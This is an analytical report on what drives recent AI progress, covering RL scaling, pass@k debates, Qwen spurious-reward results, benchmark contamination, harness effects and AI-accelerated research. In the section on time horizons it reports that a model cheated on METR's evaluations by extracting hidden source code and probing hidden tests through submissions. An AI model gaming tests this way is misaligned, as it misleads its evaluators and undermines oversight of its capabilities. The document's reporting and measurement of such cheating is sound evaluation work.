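The same method can compare successive reasoning models. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord reads OpenAI's charts as showing that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and that o3 needed about three times as many to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a larger difference. To answer about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2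 used about 5 million in December. More run-time compute can't explain why a later model does as well with about an eighth of the tokens. RL might explain it, but the later model may also have a better base model or better data.

### Longer answers or larger tasks

Much of the recent progress has been on long software projects, where higher token use is harder to interpret because a model doing a week's work will write more than one fixing a single function, just as a person would. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes dividing the model's cost by what a person would charge for the same task. If a new model completes tasks twice as long at twice the cost, the ratio is unchanged and the model has become more capable. If it can complete the longer tasks only at a larger fraction of the human cost, run-time compute is responsible,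 and the gain will run out as the model becomes as expensive as a person.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay, suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but he illustrates the argument with invented data. One reader suggested checking whether costs on METR's tasks had doubled faster than the time horizon. That would be a good test if it compared the cheapest setting at which each model succeeds, because developers often run a new model at whatever budget gives the best score.

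In reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, because developers distil large models into smaller ones, shorten their reasoning and use better chips. At the fastest rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI cautions that distilled models may look better on benchmarks than they are in practice. Falling prices make reliance on run-time compute less of a lasting burden, but they don't explain what made the first expensive success possible.

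### The case for RL as the main recent driver

The most direct argument that RL improved AI systems is that OpenAI kept improving its models without replacing the base model. In the SemiAnalysis article *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, and conclude that post-training and more RL compute alone drove 18 months of gains. If so, this was close to an ablation in which pretraining stayed the same while everything after it changed.

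Kourabi and Patel give no source for their claim that o1 and o3 share a base model, and OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed or denied it. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that o3 probably used a somewhat newer base model, GPT-4.1. He still attributed most of the gain from o1 to o3 to RL, because GPT-4.1 was not much better than GPT-4o and OpenAI had reported using ten times as much RL compute. He therefore agreed with Kourabi and Patel about the cause but not about the shared base, which would be the strongest evidence for it.

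Even if the models were confirmed to share a base model, comparing them would not isolate the effect of RL. Kourabi and Patel mention that OpenAI feeds data from its training programmes back into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL. If o3 also learned from GPT-4.5's outputs, as Epoch AI thinks possible, some of its gain came indirectly from a much larger pretraining run. The later models could also use more compute at run time.

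Developers' spending on RL environments gives the case some support. These environments are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic marking, and more than 35 companies sell them. According to Kourabi and Patel, a copy of a website for training agents costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Coding tasks can come from public software projects. The SWE-rebench pipeline, which Kourabi and Patel take as a likely model for what developers do, began with 450,000 proposed code changes. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the original programmer's fix, and the fix made all such tests pass without breaking others. After this and other filters, only 21,336 tasks remained.

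Such environments are partly an improvement in data, and Greenblatt does not count buying or hand-building them as algorithmic progress. RL needs tasks as well as a training method, so "RL caused the gain" and "better data caused the gain" can describe the same investment.

Other companies' records fit the RL explanation less well. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google spent less than 5% as much compute on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pretraining it, and they credit Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with significant gains from larger pretraining. But a small share of compute can still have a large effect. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining.

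RL meets one condition for explaining the acceleration in progress that growth in training compute fails, because the pace of RL scaling changed at around the same time. Developers went from doing very little RL on checkable tasks to increasing it roughly tenfold between model generations. The timing matches only approximately, since Epoch AI's index puts the acceleration in April 2024, five months before o1 came out.

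### How far more RL can go

Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran the largest public study of how RL responds to compute. They used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the results to

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>).

R is the success rate after RL with compute C, and R<sub>0</sub> is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C increases. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, close to the value in one set of the paper's runs, the model makes 50% of the possible gain at C<sub>mid</sub>, 90% at three times that compute and 99% at ten times, after which further RL on the same problems adds almost nothing.

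The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. They also tested which choices raise the ceiling and which only help a model reach it sooner. Doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one setup, while the order of the problems and several other details mainly affected speed. Repeated runs of the final recipe differed by about 0.02.

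A larger model had a much higher performance ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of that model's RL compute. The benefit of RL therefore depends on pretraining, and a study that varied only one of the two would not show this.

The curve describes scores on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate competition test also rose, but Khatri and colleagues did not try to establish how far the skill carries over. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the reliability of such forecasts varied with the mix of training problems and the subject tested. After a Qwen model and a Gemma model were trained on the same mathematics problems, their scores also moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

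For frontier models, outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's charts, from which OpenAI removed the compute figures. Ord infers from the spacing that both charts for o1 span a factor of about 100 in compute. That increase in run-time compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since the RL line is about half as steep, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the RL compute. This estimate is consistent with a later chart for o3, in which the score rose from 26% to 88% with about 10,000 times the compute.

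Ord argues that such poor returns were acceptable only while RL was cheap. If RL adds 1% to the cost of training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In July 2025, xAI indicated that Grok 4 had reached this point, and Ord expected that the other leading developers could make about one more tenfold increase cheaply.

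Epoch AI considers the data too limited to support the 10,000-fold figure. It notes that in Khatri and colleagues' comparison, each tenfold increase in compute improved results more than twice as much with the best recipe as with the standard one, so better methods and environments may already have changed how steeply performance rises with compute. Outsiders also disagree about how much RL compute o3 used. Greenblatt guessed that it took about as much chip time as pretraining GPT-4, whereas Ord thought it was still far less than pretraining. The charts are reasonable evidence that RL had diminishing returns on competition mathematics in 2024 and 2025, but they don't establish a law that could be used to forecast the models of late 2026.

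### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers also dispute whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary score, and pass@256 is the share of problems the model can solve given 256 attempts and a way to recognise a correct one.

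Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

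In a hypothetical example, a base model solves problem X in 30% of attempts and problem Y in 2%. After RL, it solves X in 90% of attempts but never solves Y, because training has made the approach that solves Y too unlikely. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. On 24 of 25 very hard questions from a school-level test, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the RL model's answers, which is consistent with RL having selected among existing approaches. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because it learned approaches from R1 that the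 base model lacked.

The main reply came from ProRL, a 2025 project in which Liu and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model an unusually long run of RL on varied reasoning tasks. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they objected that earlier tests had covered too few kinds of problem and stopped training before the model had time to explore. They reported that their trained model solved problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling.

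Some of ProRL's largest gains were still gains in reliability. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) gives results for a puzzle in which the solver has to colour the points of a network so that connected points have different colours. ProRL's model solved every puzzle on the first attempt, against 14% for the base model, but the base model solved them all within 64 attempts. RL replaced up to 64 attempts, and a checker to pick out the correct one, with a single attempt. That is a large practical gain, and it moves computation from run time into training, but RL did not add any puzzles to those the model could solve.

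*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a clearer case of a new ability. On one family of artificial programming puzzles, a small Qwen model fully solved none of the problems in 128 attempts. After several stages of RL, it solved all of them. The early failures don't prove that the model could never have solved one, but a rise to 100% is hard to explain as RL refining an ability the model already had.

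*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. In experiments that controlled the pretraining data, RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the RL problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. Ordinary mathematics and coding benchmarks don't meet the first condition, because pretraining data is full of mathematics and code.

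The most recent results are also mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that pass@1024 usually fell on mathematics after RL, but rose from 34% to 51% on a planning task called BoxNet. They also had a language model sort solutions by strategy. In equal-sized samples, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, though 16 attempts are too few to show that those strategies were new.

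Cai and colleagues tried to push past the limit. In each of three rounds, they selected 20 problems that the model solved rarely or never, trained it briefly on a teacher's solutions and then applied RL. Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher supplied the missing steps, the result is at least as much evidence for distillation as a source of new approaches as it is for RL.

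On present evidence, RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable in subjects that pretraining covered well, and it can add abilities in other subjects. Nearly all these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Long agent tasks may differ, because greater reliability on each step can look like a new ability on the whole task. An agent that completes each of 100 steps 90% of the time finishes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, while at 99% per step it finishes more than a third of the time.

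### What happened with Qwen

Many academic results on RL in 2025 came from experiments on one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* why this was a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some of which contained no information about the right answer, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

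| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Correct answers to a single training problem | 26.0 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 points |
| Attempts chosen at random | 21.4 points |
| Answers in the right format | 13.8 points |

For Qwen, random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The same random rewards often did nothing for Llama and OLMo models, so the gain had to be due partly to Qwen itself.

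Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to reason by writing Python code, even when it can't run the code. The model tends to be right more often when it reasons this way. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to more than 90% during training, even with uninformative rewards. Random rewards can have this effect because the training method limits how far each step can change the probability of a token. This limit ends up favouring whatever the model already does most, which in this case was writing code. Without it, random rewards should cancel out on average.

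Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It did so for none of the problems published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random and incorrect rewards did not.

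The completion test is strong evidence of contamination, but it does not show how many of the 21.4 points came from recalled answers and how many from writing more code. Both could contribute, since the model had picked up both before RL and almost any further training might bring them out.

The episode weakened many claims about RL methods. Raising Qwen2.5-Math's score by 20 points did not show that a method had taught the model mathematics, because random rewards could do the same. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes much more of the gain in its Qwen experiments to better formatting than to better reasoning, even with correct rewards. In the same study, a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model could solve all 29 of the problems that RL had apparently taught it within 64 attempts before RL training.

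Contamination also complicates the argument over whether RL creates new abilities. A base model that has memorised a solution will probably produce it somewhere in 256 attempts, which makes the base model look more capable and RL look less useful. Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen models but saw the same pattern with a Llama model, so memorisation in Qwen is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It may still have inflated the largest gaps they measured between base and RL-trained models.

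These results don't show that RL fails when the reward is informative. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, RL with correct rewards worked on fresh problems, and Khatri and colleagues' curves also held for Llama 4 Scout, a model from another family. A convincing result needs a comparison with random rewards, tests on a second model family, and problems newer than the training data. Developers of frontier models rarely publish the comparison with random rewards, which requires access to the model before RL.

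### The shape of run-time gains

Reasoning models' scores often rise in a straight line on charts where each step along the horizontal axis is a tenfold increase in tokens. Each equal gain therefore takes ten times as many tokens as the last, though developers present this as good scaling. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, also by Ord, adds that brute force can produce a similar line. If a model makes many independent attempts and a checker picks out the correct ones, its score also rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of attempts, until it levels off. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but found little in OpenAI's published data to prove it.

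A fair test would give the base model and the reasoning model the same total number of tokens. The base model could use them for many short attempts, and the reasoning model for a single long attempt. If an automatic checker chose among the short attempts, the test would have to account for the checker's help, because users rarely have a perfect checker for their own questions.

### What the harness adds

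A change in the harness can raise a model's score without any new training. A recent example is GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

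Pretraining or RL between the two tests can't explain the 37.2-point difference, because both scores are for the same model on the same day. But the gain depends on the model as well as the harness. The same features might do much less for a weaker model, or for one whose developer had not trained it to use them. Testing other models with equivalent features would show how much of the gain is specific to Astra, and token counts for both runs would show whether the second harness also used more run-time compute.

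Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, depends on the harness. It is 32.5 points with the Standard harness, which the ARC Prize Foundation treats as the like-for-like figure, and 69.7 points with the other. Treating the larger lead as the improvement in the model would attribute to training more than twice the gain that the like-for-like comparison supports. The smaller lead is still a big advance, given that the best model in March had scored 0.5%.

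Harnesses don't always matter this much. In May 2025, Greenblatt judged that harnesses had added very little to models' general ability to carry out software projects on their own. ARC-AGI-3 may be unusually sensitive to the harness because a player has to remember what it learned many moves earlier. Outsiders can measure the effect on any other benchmark by running one model in two harnesses with the same token budget, without knowing how the developer trained it.

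## Gains that come partly from the tests

A score can rise faster than the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Four mechanisms can cause this:

- Contamination lets a model recall an answer that it should have had to work out.
- Developers train on the type of task a benchmark uses, such as multiple-choice questions, without using the benchmark's own questions.
- Developers test several variants of a model, or several settings, and report the best result.
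- The model cheats during the test, for example by finding the hidden answer.

If every model scored 10 points too high, the yearly gain would still be right. The trend becomes too steep only when the inflation grows over time. Contamination tends to grow as a benchmark ages, because its questions spread across the web and end up in later models' training data. Inflation from selective reporting grows with the number of variants tested. If a developer tests ten equally good variants, and random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points above the variants' true level. A developer that used to test only one variant would appear to have gained about 3 points. Cheating adds to the trend if newer models find more loopholes and the testers miss them.

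### Looking for contamination

A developer can search its own training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. But the check covered only those training tasks, so it can't rule out that the test items were in a model's pretraining data.

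Searching training data for a benchmark's exact text misses paraphrased questions and can miss datasets derived from the benchmark, according to the review of earlier research in *BAITBENCH* (2026). Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they have to probe the model instead, as researchers did when they found that Qwen could complete published mathematics problems word for word. A positive result is strong evidence that the model saw the material in training, but a probe that finds nothing may just have been too weak.

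### Two audits of coding benchmarks

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in August 2024. Each task comes from a real issue in a public Python project, and the model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was that the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing a correct fix. One test required a function name that wasn't in the task description.

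These faults lower the scores of models that work only from the description, but a model that has seen the original fix can still pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, and the model's chain of thought included the detail that the project had added this option around the next version. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Memory may not explain all of that rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

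OpenAI also had GPT-5 question a GPT-5.2 model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how many points it adds to scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same probing found fewer and milder cases there. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from OpenAI, then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken.

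Some faults raise scores and others lower them. Tests that check too little let incomplete solutions pass, and the engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. This fault could account for at most about 9 of the 57 points gained, even if it helped none of the earlier models. The remaining faults, which mostly make correct solutions fail, affected about 25% of the tasks. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, whether from memory, by a lucky guess, or because the fault didn't make passing impossible.

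### Training on the type of task

A model can also do better on a benchmark without having seen any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt introduced the term "training on the test task" for this in 2024. The published version of their paper, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It split them at November 2023 because developers' technical reports began around then to mention practices such as adding questions and answers to the pretraining data or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores.

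They fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute.

They then gave every model the same extra training and tested it again. For multiple-choice tests, the training used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks, and for mathematics, it used about 600,000 examples.

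| Test | Newer models' lead | Gap after the same training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge (school science), as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag (common sense), as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the remaining gaps is statistically significant. As a check, the team trained only some of the older models on the tasks, which put those models ahead of the rest by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Those leads also disappeared when the team trained both groups further.

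Memorised questions probably don't explain the newer models' lead. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag usually don't show lettered options, and are scored by which answer text the model gives the highest probability. The newer models had no significant lead in that format, only when the team rewrote the questions as multiple choice. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the team removed the lettered options. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but didn't necessarily know more.

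The result weakens the case for algorithmic progress more than the case for compute. After the extra training, compute explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94%. But the improvement since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute shrank to a sixth of its size. In regressions over released models, that improvement would count as algorithmic progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar effects on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark used in the regression on 809 models.

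The adjustment may also remove some real ability, because hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples can teach a model mathematics, not just the format of a test. If newer models had such examples in their pretraining data, the GSM8K result shows that their advantage was easy to reproduce, not that it was illusory. Their lead on MMLU is harder to attribute to real ability, because changing the format alone removed it. All the models in the study predate the first reasoning models, so it does not measure how much the same practice has affected frontier models since then.

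Contamination checks would miss most training of this kind. The Apple study *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* chose web pages for their similarity to benchmark questions, but even the top-ranked pages scored only about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to models that other teams had trained to reason. It is hard to prepare models equally for mathematics, because the choice of training set alone moved one model's score on MATH-500 by more than 16 points. They instead gave each model a little RL on a single solved problem, then RL on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. To check for overfitting, they trained on half the questions and tested on the other half,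 and the scores hardly differed.

Before this short course of RL on mathematics problems, models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B led it by 27 points on average. Afterwards, the lead almost vanished, though a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But the course gives the base model much of the training the other models had already received. The result shows that those models' extra training added little beyond what a short course of RL can bring out. It doesn't show that the course adds nothing useful, and it may not apply to frontier models.

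### Three time horizons for one model

The effect of cheating depends on how the testers score it. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

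| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule changes the result by about a year and a half of progress.

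METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure can understate ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates ability. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. Undetected cheating could make even the 11.3-hour figure too high.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and partly on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That is a reasonable way to assess the risk from one model, but because the judgement depends partly on the trend, it can't be used as evidence that the trend continued.

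### How the choice of tests affects a capability index

An index such as the ECI reduces the effect of any one benchmark's faults, but its result still depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues tested this by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times. The yearly gain of the best models was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units, compared with 0.55 for the full set. The choice of benchmarks can therefore change the measured rate by about a fifth in either direction.

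The index also gives extra weight to skills that several benchmarks cover. If one benchmark were split into two similar halves, the fitting program would count it twice, even though the models' answers would be the same. When a model had several scores on the same benchmark from different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest, which builds a little selective reporting into the index. Many scores also come from outside sources that used different test harnesses.

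The index becomes imprecise when few tests are hard enough for the best models. With a slope of 1, a model's score rises from 50% to 73% as its capability goes from matching the benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it. Going from four to five units above raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. On very hard tests, most models score near zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. When only one model does well on a new test, its score mainly determines the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and other tests are needed to estimate the level of each.

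This imprecision matters most for claims about recent acceleration, including those based on Anthropic's version of the index, because they depend on the newest models, which have the fewest suitable tests. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 spans about half a year of progress at the recent rate.

### How much of the trend the tests can explain

The most direct estimate for frontier models comes from the paper behind the index, in which Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had reported a score with ten on which none had. If developers trained for the reported benchmarks or published only their best results, models should look more capable on those nine. Models did look more capable on them, but only by 0.12 units, or less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

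The index began to rise faster in April 2024, and by the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it had gained about 0.45 units beyond the old trend. If all 0.12 units of inflation built up in that period, inflated scores would explain about a quarter of the acceleration and 14% of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The timing is plausible, since training on the test task became common a few months before the acceleration. The true share could be larger, because practice with multiple-choice questions or coding tests may raise scores on both groups of benchmarks.

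Contamination probably doesn't explain most of the gains, because AI systems have also done well on new or unpublished problems. Leading systems reached the gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems were new. Scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games also rose steeply within six months. The systems may have trained on similar problems, but if that training lets a model solve problems it has never seen, it has gained a real ability, even if a narrow one.

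Naam's figures for research at OpenAI and METR's evaluation-design task both showed models doing less well on real work than benchmarks suggest. Inflated scores may contribute to this gap, but so may the fact that real tasks are often harder for a computer to check, and therefore harder to train on.

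## AI tools that speed up AI research

The last candidate cause is that AI tools speed up AI research. In this explanation, the tools raise researchers' output, the extra output yields better algorithms, data and training environments, and these make the next models improve faster. If those models are also better research tools, the process becomes a loop, often called recursive self-improvement. How well models do on real work matters more for this explanation than for the others, because AI tools can speed up research only through the work they actually do there.

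### Where the chain leaks

Testing research ideas takes compute. If AI tools double the number of promising ideas but a company's chips can test only as many as before, the extra ideas have to wait. Spare compute seems to be rare. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a week in August when new security rules cut the chips used for RL on its Astra-class models by 59%. RL work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity that same week.

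Diminishing returns cause another loss, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort.

The tools may also speed up work that is not the bottleneck. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes 70%. Tools that make coding four times as fast would make the whole project only 1.29 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only 1.43 times as fast.

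### From uplift to speed-up

A simple formula combines these losses into one number:

speed-up in progress = uplift<sup>elasticity</sup>.

The elasticity is roughly the percentage by which progress speeds up when researchers' output rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, doubling output doubles the rate of progress, while at 0, extra output makes no difference.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners in April, contains enough information to estimate the elasticity. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them than they would be with no AI at all. The geometric mean of their answers, an average suited to multiples, was about 4×. Anthropic put the resulting speed-up in overall progress below 2×, and estimated that doubling progress this way would take roughly ten times as much uplift. An uplift of 40 would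 then double progress, which gives

elasticity = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19, and speed-up = 4<sup>0.19</sup> ≈ 1.3.

The system card gives neither figure; both are calculated from the company's statement. The result doesn't depend much on the exact value of "roughly ten times". If the true factor were 5, the speed-up would be about 1.4, and if it were 20, about 1.2.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts the 4× figure and cites Greenblatt's estimate that the true uplift was about 1.6×. Todd thinks this would make progress about 1.2 times as fast, which implies an elasticity of 0.39, twice Anthropic's. The table shows how much the answer depends on the elasticity.

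| Elasticity | Speed-up if uplift is 1.6× | Speed-up if uplift is 4× | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.05 | 1.15 | about 1,000× |
| 0.19 (implied by Anthropic) | 1.09 | 1.30 | about 40× |
| 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.52 | 10× |
| 0.39 (implied by Todd) | 1.20 | 1.72 | 6× |
| 0.50 | 1.26 | 2.00 | 4× |

If the elasticity were 0.5, the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would already have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic's conclusion that the rate had not doubled therefore depends on a low elasticity, and nobody has published a good measurement of one. Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier, inconclusive attempt by two of them to estimate how easily research labour can replace experimental compute.

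The formula also assumes that the elasticity stays the same however large the uplift is. In the coding example, a fourfold uplift gives almost the same speed-up as Anthropic's figures imply, but no uplift in coding could double the project's pace. If experiments are a hard limit of this kind, even a 40-fold uplift would not double the pace.

### How much the tools help

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. METR ran one in 2025 with experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each task. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the AI models of early 2025 slowed these developers down. Todd notes that the developers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. This is the main reason to distrust surveys of self-reported uplift.

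METR's follow-up found that newer models speed developers up materially, but METR now considers the trial design unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. For example, if AI made half of a developer's tasks three times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast, and the developer withheld the first half, the trial would measure a speedup of only 1.2 times. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

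Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task a misleading measure of productivity. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, while four agents working in parallel finish four such tasks in four hours. The developer gets twice as much done even though each task takes twice as long.

Without a usable trial, researchers have gone back to surveys. In one, METR surveyed technical workers, whose reported gains ranged from 1.4× to 2×. OpenAI instead asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was up to 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), covers the survey, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the answers.

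If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as a full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.6). The answer about compute helps estimate the elasticity. If doubling both people and compute would double progress, and losing 40% of the people hurts as much as losing 30% of the compute, then the elasticity for people is about 0.41 and the agents speed up progress by a factor of about 1.2. Both figures are close to Todd's. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the question was hypothetical and the assumption about doubling ignores diminishing returns.

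### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI also measures how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the November figures. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

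The rate varies greatly with the kind of work:

| Work given to agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and tests | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

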